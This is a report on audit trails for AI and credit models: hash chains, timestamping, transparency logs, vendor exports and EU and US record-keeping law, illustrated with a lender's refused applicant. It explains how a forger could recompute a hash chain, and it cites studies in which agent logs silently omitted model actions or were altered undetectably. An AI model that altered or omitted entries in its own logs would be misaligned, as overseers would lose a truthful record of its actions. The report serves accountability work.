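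Both sets of rules mainly cover people and firms, and the comparison with financial audit is weaker for tools. Deloitte audits Microsoft, and its staff can add up Microsoft's figures in Excel, a Microsoft product. This is not a concern, because anyone can check the total with a calculator. Promptfoo generates the test questions and can also grade the answers, and no calculation can settle whether a chatbot's reply was harmful. AI testing therefore needs rules about who owns the tool, which accountancy has largely not needed.

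Financial auditors also have agreed accounting standards and a legal right to see the client's books. There is no comparable standard for how many successful attacks make a chatbot unsafe, so whoever picks the attacks influences the verdict more than an accountant's software does. A lender testing OpenAI's model can usually only send it questions and read the replies.

In another respect, the rules for financial auditors are stricter than most AI testing needs. Investors all rely on the same published opinion and can't repeat the audit themselves, whereas a lender can repeat a chatbot test in an afternoon and would gain little from changing its tools every five years. The stricter approach makes sense when an auditor publishes a comparison between OpenAI's models and a competitor's. That auditor should name the tool's owner, the tool's version and the grading model, say what data left the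 auditor's machines, and repeat some of the tests with a tool that neither developer owns.

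## What an audit trail must contain to remain usable

Three years after the lender refused the loan application of 3 March, the applicant challenges the decision. They want to know what counted against them and suspect the model was already going wrong that month. The monitoring vendor has since closed, the analyst who reviewed the March alert has left, and the lender uses a newer model. The lender's answer depends on its audit trail, the stored records that let a later reader reconstruct what a system did, how people tested it and who approved it.

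*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar case at an imaginary bank, where a customer complains about a chatbot's mortgage advice months after receiving it. The bank needs to know which version of the chatbot was running, with which settings, and who had authorized it. These details are often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The paper therefore proposes keeping approvals and waivers in the same trail as technical events.

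### What the lender needs to reconstruct the refusal

| Item | For the March refusal | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Income, debts and missed payments as the model received them | Nobody can tell a bad decision from a wrong figure |
| Output | The 50% estimate, the refusal and the reasons sent to the applicant | The lender cannot show what it decided or told the applicant |
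| Model version | The saved model and the software it ran on | A rerun gives the new model's estimate |
| Settings | The 60% cut-off for loans and the 0.1 limit for drift | An estimate of 50% does not explain a refusal |
| Reference data | Applications from the reference period; background data for explanations | The lender cannot recompute the drift index or the attributions |
| Metric code | The drift formula, income bands and treatment of blanks | A recalculation may give 0.02 instead of 0.17 |
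| Alerts | Date, figure, limit and recipient | The lender cannot show that its monitoring worked |
| Human actions and approvals | The analyst's note; who approved the model and the cut-off | Nobody can explain why the lender kept using the model |

The lender's ordinary loan file may not contain the original input, because staff may have corrected or updated the file since March. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue of criteria for assessing AI systems, adds random seeds to the list for methods that involve chance. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) includes how the system presented information to its users, and stresses recording "what actually occurs". For example, a written procedure requiring analysts to review every alert does not show that anyone reviewed a particular alert.

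A conventional credit model should give the same estimate whenever the input, version and software are the same, but a chatbot may not. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out that an auditor who replays an agent's decision and gets a different answer cannot tell whether chance, a new model version or a changed input caused the difference. If the audit trail records the version and settings, the auditor can rule out some of these causes.

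People's reasons for a decision are harder to recover than numbers. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) argues that a decision record should let a reader explain the decision, see its limits, recompute it and challenge it. If the decision rested on judgement, the record can state that nobody can recompute it, and why. A note that the analyst writes three years after the decision may be accurate, but a reader cannot distinguish it from an excuse.

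Requiring staff to fill in a form does not ensure a usable record. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records and ran them through an automatic format check. The check caught every version that lacked a required field and none of the others. It accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route for a challenge were all blank. Brandes also examined 25 real statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content. Of these, 18 had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule.

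### Four ways a record can fail

A usable record has to exist, be readable, be unaltered and allow someone to recompute its result. Any one of these can fail while the other three hold:

- The record may not exist. The lender has the March drift figure and the data behind it, all readable and intact, but nobody recorded who approved the model.
- The lender may be unable to read it. The alert history is in a database that only the vendor's program can open. The file is complete and unchanged, and the program would still produce 0.17 if anyone could start it.
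- Someone may have altered it. After the complaint arrives, a manager rewrites the analyst's note to sound more thorough. Anyone can read the note, and the drift index still comes out at 0.17.
- Nobody may be able to recompute it. The lender can prove that its exported report is the original but no longer has the applications behind the figure.

A backup helps with the first problem but not the third, because it will copy an altered note as readily as an honest one.

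### How a hash chain reveals a change

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code, its hash. Changing the record almost always changes the hash. In a hash chain, each hash also depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, and ‖ means writing the previous hash and the new record one after the other. Real systems often use SHA-256. To show the method, the example below uses a simpler function that divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from an arbitrary value of 10.

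| Record | Meaning | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | The model estimates a 50% chance of repayment | 1050 ÷ 97 leaves 80 | 80 |
| 17 | The drift index is 0.17 | 8017 ÷ 97 leaves 63 | 63 |
| 08 | Analyst number 8 closes the alert | 6308 ÷ 97 leaves 3 | 03 |

Suppose someone later changes the 17 to 09, so that March appears to have needed no alert. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 55 for the second hash, but the stored hash is 63. The forger can replace the 63 with 55, but then the third hash should be 76, not the stored 03. The forger has to recalculate every later hash to hide a change to one record.

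The toy function has only 97 possible results, so different records will often share a hash. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, which is meant to make it impractical to find a false record with the same hash as the real one. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a chain of this kind in 2,000 randomised trials, and the chain exposed every change to the stored records.

### What a hash chain cannot prove

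A forger who controls the whole file can recalculate every hash. The forged chain 80, 55, 76 is internally consistent, so only someone who kept the original final hash, 03, can detect the forgery. Deleting the third record is even easier, because the remaining hashes, 80 and 63, still match their records. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a log for screen-sharing assistants, acknowledges that its check accepts a shortened log and even an empty one. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying a chain can confirm that nobody has truncated it, but this is true only if the auditor has the latest hash from a separate source.

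A chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If the tool had never recorded the drift index, the analyst's entry would have followed the first record directly, with a hash of 54, and the check would have passed. The chain cannot show that a record is true, either. If the tool had wrongly recorded 09 from the start, the chain would have protected that wrong value from later changes.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the reliability of AI agents' logs, which are usually written by the same program that runs the agent. The researchers made one such program omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others, and the log's hash chain passed the check all 28 times. Even without such interference, SWE-agent, a widely used program of this type, left some of the model's actions out of its log in 19 of 28 runs. When three people carefully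 read each record, the majority flagged only 37% of the altered records, along with 10% of the clean ones. Comparing each log with a second one, kept outside the program, exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

The lender already has a second record of some events. If its loan system shows 1,000 decisions for March and the monitoring log shows 970, then 30 never reached the log. Its mail server should hold a copy of every alert the vendor emailed. These systems belong to the lender, so they are not fully independent, but a dishonest manager would have to alter several of them consistently. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues who had falsified records.

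A gap does not prove misconduct either. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a storage migration destroys an hour of approval records. An email from that hour has no surviving approval, but Zhao classes the case as undecidable rather than as a violation because the approval may have existed. The same reasoning applies if the lender claims that an analyst reviewed every alert. One alert shown to be unreviewed disproves the claim, but proving it requires evidence that the list of alerts is complete. If the vendor deleted that list, the lender may be unable to prove or disprove the claim.

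### Why the vendor should not hold the only proof

Suppose the lender exported its records and their hashes, but only the vendor kept a separate copy of the final hash. Once the vendor deletes that copy, an auditor cannot rule out that the lender recently changed the records and recalculated the chain. The applicant's complaint gives the lender an obvious motive to do so. If the vendor instead held the only copy of the records and deleted it, the auditor would have nothing to check.

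Signed or encrypted records can be used only with the right keys. A vendor can sign a record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks protection on four levels (none, append-only, hash-chained and signed) and puts signatures at the top because an outsider can check them without the original system. But the outsider still needs the public key and evidence that it belonged to the vendor, which may be hard to find once the vendor's website has gone. Anyone who obtained the secret key from the closed company could also sign new records with old dates. If the vendor encrypted the records and only it could decrypt them, nobody can read the lender's copy, even if the file is intact.

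A date inside a record proves little, because a forger can type any date. An external timestamping service can provide better evidence without seeing the record. The lender sends it the final hash, and the service adds the time and signs both. If the lender sent the hash 03 in early April, it can show that those records existed by then, and a forged chain ending in 76 will not match. The timestamp proves only that the record existed by that time, not when the lender made the decision. If the lender timestamps its files the day after a complaint, the timestamp is very little evidence of what they contained in March.

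*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling and logging what agents do, includes a function that returns the latest hash so that the operator can store it elsewhere. The last good opportunity to do this is when the vendor gives notice that it is closing. The lender can then ask the vendor to sign a list of hashes of the exported files, and have another company timestamp the list.

### Certificate Transparency as a working example

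The web already has public logs that work on this principle. A browser trusts a website partly because a certificate authority has issued the site a certificate, a file that ties its name to a cryptographic key. In 2011 attackers broke into one authority, DigiNotar, and issued false certificates, including one for Google. Google engineers then proposed Certificate Transparency, the system in which certificate authorities now submit certificates to public logs run by several organisations. Each log returns a signed, timestamped receipt, and major browsers reject certificates that lack the receipts they require. Google can check the logs for certificates for its own site that it never ordered.

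Each log builds a tree by hashing its certificates, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. To prove that a certificate is among a million, the log needs to supply only about 20 hashes. It can also prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's, so outsiders who saved yesterday's final hash will notice if the log's operator changes or drops an old entry.

A lender could send a hash of each month's records to a similar log without publishing anything about its applicants. If the lender kept the log's receipt, it would still have it after the vendor closed, and using a second log would protect against the closure of the first. But the lender's log is less likely to be complete, because browsers give certificate authorities a strong reason to log every certificate, while a loan refusal takes effect whether or not the lender logs it. False entries would also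 be harder to detect, since nobody can tell from a hash that a loan record is false, whereas Google can recognise a false certificate by looking at it.

Several proposals would bring such logs to AI agents. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) describes an append-only log modelled on Certificate Transparency. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) would use receipts to make it hard to deny later that a record existed. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that someone other than the operator hold the evidence, because operators can change logs they control. The IETF draft *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) covers signed records of conversations with agents.

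All four are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A draft lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. These versions of the Emirdag, Kuehlewind and Hood drafts were due to expire between 15 October and 27 November 2026. The general specifications they build on, for transparency logs and signed receipts, are already published, so a lender can timestamp its records without waiting for an AI-specific standard.

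### What an export leaves out

An export can be complete by the vendor's definition and still lack things an auditor needs. The documentation for Neptune, Humanloop and Langfuse shows four common gaps.

To remain usable, an audit trail must preserve the links between its records. In Neptune, a training run could branch off from an earlier run, and the link showed which earlier work a model had inherited. Neptune promised to preserve this structure "as closely as possible" when moving data to other tools. According to Neptune's export instructions, Comet does not support such links and Weights & Biases supports them only partly. The instructions for MLflow are contradictory, describing the links both as saved in tags and as ignored. Trainy's *Exporting Neptune Runs* keeps them only as descriptive notes. The lender would have a similar problem if its analyst's note referred to "alert 4417"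 and the new tool renumbered the alerts. It should keep a list matching the old numbers to the new ones.

Comments are easy to lose because they are often attached to a report rather than to the data. Neptune let authors add comments, links and images to reports and kept each published version, but its export left out reports altogether. A customer could save the current report as a picture, but the picture would not show how the report had changed before someone relied on it.

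Customers may need to export the history of who opened or changed records separately. Langfuse's *Exports of Datasets and Audit Logs* (2025) describes separate downloads for test data and the audit log, so a customer who downloads only the test data will not have the log. Humanloop's list of exports included neither access history nor account settings, which the company deleted. A former customer might be able to show that a prompt changed in May but not who had permission to change it.

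Dashboard settings determine what people see. Neptune's *Gather and share insights* explains that saved views contained filters and groupings. A filter that hid telephone applications could make a chart look reassuring, and the exported figures would not reveal it. Some settings were never on Neptune's servers. If a viewer smoothed the curves in a published report, that setting stayed in their browser unless they saved it in a new draft. An export could not show that the person who approved a model had looked at a smoothed curve.

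What gets transferred also depends on the migration program. Neptune's own program could transfer files to Comet, but Comet's *Migrate Data from Neptune* describes a different program and lists the data it transfers as settings, measurements, metadata and the run's owner. A list of what a program leaves out is more useful to a customer than a list of what it transfers. Neptune (2022) published a list of omissions for a tool that imported records from Weights & Biases, and the omissions included saved models.

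### Statistical profiles and raw records

Some vendors avoid holding individual records. WhyLabs, which closed its hosted service after Apple bought the company, stored only statistical profiles. BigDATAwire's *WhyLabs Goes In Search of AI Observability* (2022) describes how the company's software ran on the customer's own systems and summarised the data there. Andy Dang, a co-founder, said he found it wrong to store a copy of customers' data.

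A profile is enough for some checks. An auditor can calculate the drift index of 0.17 from the shares of applicants in the three income bands, for March and for the reference period, without anyone's name or income. But those shares don't show what this applicant earned or owed, so the auditor cannot use them to explain the refusal.

Profiles may not settle a fairness question either. Suppose the March profile shows 500 men, 500 women and 525 acceptances. Those totals fit acceptance rates of 60% for men and 45% for women, or the reverse. To tell which, the lender would have needed to decide in advance to keep a separate profile for each group.

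The privacy benefit is large but incomplete, because a profile that records the highest income records one person's income. A vendor that never received the raw data also has none to return or delete when it closes. The lender can get the same benefit by sending the vendor only profiles and keeping the individual records itself. If the lender keeps only the profiles, an export program cannot help it answer the applicant.

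### Keeping less, for less time, with fewer readers

The record of a loan decision is small, so keeping every one costs little. If the lender handles 200,000 applications a year and each record takes 10 kilobytes, a year's records take 2 gigabytes. Nakrani found that a hash chain adds tens of microseconds of computing per record. At 50 microseconds, that adds up to ten seconds a year. Saved models, chat logs and the staff time needed to get old software running cost far more.

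Privacy is the better objection, because the lender would hold details of people's debts for years after refusing them loans, and thieves or curious employees might read those details. The lender can reduce this risk by treating some records differently from others, within legal retention periods.

| Records | Who can open them | When to delete or reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes, dates, model versions and approvals | Risk staff and auditors | Last |
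| Inputs, outputs and explanations for each decision | Named staff handling a complaint or audit, with a log of each access | Once nobody can still challenge the decision; keep a profile |
| Full chatbot conversations | A smaller group | Soon, unless there is a complaint or incident |
| Abandoned experiments and routine system readings | Engineers | Within months |

The audit trail should include accepted applications as well as refusals. Keeping only the refusals, which are the decisions people usually challenge, would save space, but the lender could not then recompute its drift index or compare acceptance rates.

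Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting hashes and redacted summaries in the main trail, with pointers to fuller logs that fewer people can open. This limits who sees sensitive data, but a pointer to the vendor's server stops working when the vendor closes, so the lender also has to copy the restricted logs and update the pointers.

Deleting a record's contents need not break the hash chain. The system in *aiAuthZ* chains a hash of each record's contents rather than the contents. When a record is old enough, the system erases the contents, keeps the hash and logs the erasure, so an auditor can still check the chain. But a bare hash can reveal a short entry, because someone can try every plausible income until one matches. A long random number, added to each record before hashing and erased with the contents, prevents this. After the erasure, the lender can still prove that it made a decision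 on 3 March and has not altered the entry, but it can no longer recompute the applicant's score.

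## Who must keep the records, by law and by contract

Most laws on keeping AI and credit records place the duty on the lender, even when a vendor stores the records. If the vendor closes and deletes them, the lender is still accountable to its regulator. Their contract mainly determines what the lender can demand from the vendor, although EU law now sets some of the terms.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

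The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has detailed rules for systems it classes as high-risk. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act marked up with this year's amendments, shows that these include systems for judging people's creditworthiness, unless their purpose is to detect fraud. Under the Act, a provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses it. The lender is both, because it trained its own credit model and uses it. If it had bought the model from a scoring company, it would be only a deployer.

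| Article | Who has the duty | What it covers | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | The system must be able to log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Technical documentation, quality-management documents and the declaration that the system complies | Ten years from launch |
| 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | At least six months |
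| 26(6) | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | At least six months |

Article 12 lists the contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. For a credit model, the log must cover events that help to reveal risks and monitor the system, and the provider must work out which events those are. The provider may well log each applicant's income and debts, but the article does not mention these or the income bands behind a drift index.

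The six-month minimum is short for lending. For the refusal of 3 March, it would end on 3 September, before the auditor arrives in October. The period must also suit the system's purpose, which arguably means a longer period for loans, because applicants can complain years later. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, so a bank has to check those rules too.

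The log duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and neither article defines control. A log in the lender's own database clearly qualifies. If the log is on the vendor's server but the vendor must return it on request, a regulator could reasonably decide that the lender controls it. Nobody controls a log that the vendor has deleted, so the lender could argue that it had none to keep, but that argument would be weak if the lender had ignored a shutdown notice.

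These duties are also limited to logs that the high-risk system itself generates, such as the credit model's record of each score. They may not cover the March alert or the analyst's note, because a separate program produced the alert and a person wrote the note.

Article 18 protects test evidence better. The technical documentation must describe the test data and metrics, including those for discriminatory effects, and contain test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people. A lender that tested its model in an experiment tracker like Neptune before launch must keep this evidence for ten years, which is longer than many start-ups last. The documentation must also describe how the lender monitors the model after launch, but it need not include every monthly result. Because the ten years run from launch, a provider whose model is used to refuse an applicant nine years after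 launch could discard the documentation a year later.

One of this year's amendments requires the lender to delete some of its evidence. Under Article 4a, organisations may, in exceptional cases, use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to find and correct bias. They must not let "other parties" access the data, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. Years later, the lender could therefore still have a signed report of an ethnicity test but not the data needed to rerun it. The lender would also need legal advice before sending such data to a hosted tool, because the article does not specify whether a vendor working on the lender's instructions counts as another party. Self-hosted software would avoid that question.

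### When the AI Act's duties begin

None of the four duties in the table applies yet. They were due to start for credit models on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A lender that launches a credit model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties, even though they would apply from the first day to an identical model that a competitor launches a month later. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, by which date their providers and deployers must comply.

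### What the Act requires when a provider or a certifier closes

*Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires each EU country to set conditions for keeping the documentation available to its authorities when a provider goes bankrupt or stops trading before the ten years are over.

That rule doesn't cover an ordinary monitoring vendor, because the lender is the provider of the credit model that the vendor's software monitors. If the vendor had also sold the lender the credit model, the rule would cover the model's documentation, but not the logs or the alert history. It would also give access to that documentation to the authorities, not to the lender.

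The Act has much fuller rules for notified bodies, organisations that a national authority has approved to assess high-risk systems and certify them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36* sets out what happens when one of them stops work, under rules that have applied since August 2025:

- A body that plans to stop must tell the authority and the affected providers at least a year ahead. If the closure is unplanned, it must tell them as soon as possible.
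- Its certificates can remain valid for nine months after it stops, but only if another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility for the systems.
- The new body must fully reassess those systems within the nine months before it issues its own certificates.
- The authority withdraws the closed body's approval and makes sure that its files survive, so that other authorities can ask for them.

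If the authority withdraws a body's approval because the body failed in its duties, certificates can also stay valid for nine months, subject to a safety check and a replacement body taking over. The authority can extend this in three-month steps, up to 12 months.

The Act gives customers of a monitoring vendor no equivalent protection. It sets no notice period for the vendor, requires no successor and makes no authority responsible for saving the vendor's files. The rules on notified bodies do not help the lender either, because providers of credit models assess their own compliance. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric ones can currently require a notified body, though the Commission can extend the requirement to credit models.

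It makes sense, up to a point, to treat notified bodies and monitoring vendors differently. The state approves notified bodies, and some companies cannot sell their products without a certificate, so the state has to deal with the consequences when a body disappears. The lender chose its own monitoring vendor and can choose another. A law requiring a year's notice would also do little good if the vendor could no longer pay for its servers. The rule on files would be easier to extend to vendors, since storing records costs much less than running a service, but somebody would have to protect the personal data in the records.

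### The written agreement with a supplier

From December 2027, Article 25(4) of the Act will require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies tools or services "used or integrated" in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* reproduces the explanatory text, which mentions suppliers for "model testing and evaluation". The duty therefore probably covers a vendor whose code runs inside the lender's loan system. It is less clear whether it covers a tool that only analyses exported files.

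The lender could use this duty to demand an export before a closure, because it cannot meet Article 18 without its test records. But as Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, the Act does not specify what a supplier has to hand over. Schnurr also warns that suppliers who find the duty uncertain or excessive may stop selling to high-risk customers. The think tank that published the paper counts among its members Apple and Microsoft, which both supply such customers, but a vendor with 50 employees would have even more reason to worry about an open-ended duty.

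This year's amendments added a breach of Article 25(4) to the offences that can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The new entry refers to the obligations of "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator leaves out companies that only supply tools. If the lender and vendor have no agreement, the lender therefore seems more likely to be fined than the vendor.

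Article 25(4) does not help a lender that bought its credit model, because the agreement is between the model's provider and the provider's suppliers. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, according to the European Commission's *Recital 89*, which only encourages them to document their work. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reports that the Commission also promised guidelines on responsibilities between providers and suppliers.

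### Exit planning under EU financial law

The AI Act requires providers to include "security-of-supply" measures in their quality management, and these could well cover the loss of a vendor. Regulated banks meet this requirement by following the governance rules in financial law, which set more specific duties.

The most important of these rules are in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It covers banks, insurers, payment companies and many other financial firms, although a lender that takes no deposits may fall outside it. Every contract a bank signs for IT services must explain how the bank will recover its data, in an easily accessible format, if the supplier becomes insolvent, closes or ends the contract. The contract must also set out notice periods and termination rights.

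DORA requires more when the service supports a "critical or important" function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. The bank must then document, test and review an exit plan, and the contract must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running.

At a bank that depends on lending, the decision to grant loans probably counts as a critical function. Monitoring the model is harder to classify. Lending continues when monitoring stops, which suggests that monitoring is less important, but the bank may then be unable to show that it controls the model. The bank makes this judgement itself, and deciding that the function is not critical can save it much work. It then keeps the contract clause on recovering its data, but DORA no longer guarantees it an exit plan or a transition period.

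A small vendor has to accept these terms if it wants banks as customers, but DORA does not make it a regulated company. European supervisors directly oversee only the IT suppliers they consider critical to the financial system, such as the largest cloud companies. With any other supplier, the bank remains fully responsible for its own compliance, whatever the supplier does.

### US guidance and Regulation B

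On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, the danger of losses or bad decisions from faulty models. The new guidance, which is in force in late 2026, comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The OCC published it with *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the documents the agencies withdrew, including the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

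SR 11-7 advised banks to have contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable. The new guidance also covers third-party models, according to Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, but it is explicitly non-binding. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) applies to every institution the FDIC supervises, but the agency expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

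The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains. It therefore covers a lender's credit model but not its chatbot. Vendors such as Fiddler and Arize, however, have been moving away from credit models and towards agents.

Orrick's list of withdrawn documents does not include the agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships. The guidance advises banks to plan for the end of a contract before signing it, including the return or destruction of data and a move to another supplier. It also suggests software escrow, in which an independent company holds the vendor's source code. This is also guidance, and a bank can adapt it to the size of the risk.

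Regulation B, which implements the US law against discrimination in lending, requires a lender to keep records for 25 months after telling a consumer about its decision. The lender must keep the application, the other recorded information it used and the reasons it gave for any refusal. If a computer made the decision using only the details entered into it, the lender can keep those details instead of the whole written application. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep the records until the case ends.

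If the lender sent its refusal on 3 March 2026, it would have to keep these records until 3 April 2028. The applicant who complains after three years would be nearly a year too late to rely on that duty. US law generally allows five years to sue for credit discrimination, so a cautious lender would keep the records for longer than Regulation B requires. The rule covers records of the individual decision but not the monthly drift index, so a lender could comply fully and still be unable to show that its monitoring worked in March.

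### Whether the EU Data Act helps when the vendor leaves

The EU Data Act gives customers of cloud services, including most hosted software, the right to move to another supplier or to their own machines. Its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025. The contract can require up to two months' notice. The vendor then normally has up to 30 days to complete the move, while keeping the service running and giving reasonable help. After that, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data before the vendor erases it. The vendor can charge for the costs of switching only until 12 January 2027.

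The customer has to start the switching process. The switching rules do not require a vendor to stay in business or to give a minimum period of notice before closing. A customer that hears of a closure can still ask to switch while its contract is running. It should do so immediately, because the 30 days for retrieving data follow an agreed transition, and a customer that never asked to switch may not get them.

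Suppose the lender is an EU bank, and its vendor announces on 1 March 2028 that it will close 90 days later, on 30 May. The bank asks to switch the same day. If its contract requires the full two months' notice, the move starts on 1 May and may last until 31 May, the day after the closure. The bank would then have until 30 June to retrieve its data. The vendor cannot keep to this timetable if it deletes everything on 30 May, so the bank has a good argument for an extension. But the extension may be hard to enforce if the vendor has no staff left by June.

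The export must include the bank's input data, the results and the metadata for both, but it can leave out the vendor's trade secrets. The bank should therefore get its drift figures but might not get the code that calculated them.

The Data Act's rules on unfair terms may be more useful when the vendor is the one leaving. They apply to data-related terms that one business imposes on another without real negotiation. A term is presumed unfair if it lets the business that imposed it end the contract at unreasonably short notice, or if it prevents the other side from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable time after the contract ends. A standard clause that allowed a vendor to close and delete everything within a week could well be presumed unfair. But the rule on notice has an exception for "serious grounds", and a vendor running out of money would probably claim that exception.

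In November 2025 the Commission proposed exempting small and mid-sized vendors, including many assurance start-ups, from most of the switching rules for contracts signed by 12 September 2025. Customers with older contracts should therefore check the current text of the rules.

### What the contract can add

The notice period should be at least as long as the lender needs to replace the tool. In the earlier timetable, replacement took one analyst 98 days, so 90 days' notice would be too short, while 180 would leave time for holidays and slow purchasing. The clause should also cover the removal of individual functions. Otherwise, a vendor could withdraw its fairness metrics, as Fiddler did, without having to give notice. The notice should go to a shared address in the risk department, not to one employee.

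If the vendor promises to return "customer data", the lender may get back its loan applications but not its alerts, notes or settings, which the vendor may regard as part of its own product. The contract should list each kind of record to be exported and name a documented file type that other software can read. It should also let the lender run a full export at any time. If the lender does this every quarter and checks the result, it will have a usable copy even if the vendor later fails to cooperate.

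**Help with transition** is easier to enforce if the contract specifies an amount, such as 40 hours of an engineer's time and 30 days of read-only access after the service stops. A lender that pays monthly could also hold back the last payment until it has checked its exported data, but a lender that has paid for a year in advance can only ask for a refund.

A **change-of-control** clause gives the customer rights when somebody buys the vendor. It typically requires the vendor to tell the customer and may let the customer leave early with a refund, but it does not require the buyer to keep the product. A clause that covers only a sale of the vendor's shares might not apply when customers need it most, such as after a purchase of selected technology, like TruEra's, or the hiring of a team, like Humanloop's. The lender's clause should therefore also cover a sale of the product's technology,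 the departure of most of the engineers and any decision to stop developing the product.

A **deletion certificate** is a signed statement of what the vendor erased and when. The lender needs one to show that it did not leave applicants' data with a company that no longer exists. The certificate should cover backups and any subcontractors, and the contract should forbid deletion until the lender has confirmed that its copy works or a final deadline has passed. Without a deadline, a lender that never replies could force the vendor to keep personal data indefinitely.

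Under a **software escrow** agreement, an agent holds the vendor's source code and releases it to the customer if a listed event occurs. Many agreements list only insolvency or a failure to provide support. Neptune and Humanloop closed without announcing an insolvency, so a customer whose agreement covered only insolvency would probably not have received the code. The lender should add the end of the service to the listed events and ask the agent to check that the deposited code is complete and recent.

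A complete copy of the code is not enough to restore a hosted service. The vendor's engineers ran the code on rented servers, with a database, passwords, encryption keys and connections to other companies' software. The lender would have to recreate all of these and find people who could learn an unfamiliar program. The agent can't hand over the vendor's servers, because they also hold other customers' data. Even if the lender got everything working, its database would be empty unless it had exported its records before the vendor closed.

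Some escrow agents also offer to hold installation scripts and regular backups of a customer's data, which solves more of the problem but costs more. Escrow works better for self-hosted software, because the customer already has the servers and the data. A bank using self-hosted Neptune could have kept using the software with only the installation files and a permanent licence key, without reading the source code.

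**Insolvency** weakens most of the other clauses. Under US bankruptcy law, a failed vendor can usually abandon a contract, leaving the customer to claim damages alongside the vendor's other creditors. The same law lets a customer keep using software it has licensed, but does not force the vendor to keep hosting it. In any country, a vendor that stops paying its cloud bill may lose its servers before a court considers its customers' contracts.

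### A 90-day closure under these rules

The table applies these rules and terms to the bank whose vendor announced its closure on 1 March 2028. The bank developed its own credit model and launched it in January 2028, so the AI Act's duties apply.

| What is at stake | Who remains liable | Protection that works | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after 30 May | Bank | DORA exit plan and transition period, if the bank classed the function as critical or important | One analyst needs 98 days to replace the tool |
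| Test reports from before the launch | Bank, as provider, until January 2038 | Copies in the bank's own technical documentation | The AI Act's bankruptcy rule does not reach the vendor |
| Logs of individual decisions | Bank, for at least six months, if it controls them | Bank's own loan system; DORA clause on recovering data | Articles 19 and 26 do not explain what control means |
| Alerts and analysts' notes | Bank, under its governance rules | Export clause that names them | The AI Act has no clear retention period for them |
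| Personal data on the vendor's servers | Bank and vendor | Data protection law; deletion certificate | Bank cannot check every backup |
| Closure comes early because the vendor runs out of money on 10 April | Bank | Bank's last routine export | Promises of notice, help and refunds may become claims against an insolvent company |

With a second analyst, the bank could replace the tool in 84 days and finish six days before the closure. It would have to start on the day of the announcement, which is realistic only if its exit plan already names a replacement tool and the staff who will do the work.

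The early closure would be harder to handle, because the bank would have only 40 days' warning and might find the service already switched off. If it had made its usual quarterly export on 31 March, it would be missing ten days of records, many of which it could recover from its own loan system. If it had been waiting until May to export everything at once, it could lose the whole alert history.

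## Whether open-source code keeps a tool alive

Open-source code is available from the start, unlike code held in escrow. Its developer publishes it under a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and share it. Under the usual licences, the developer cannot take back versions already published.

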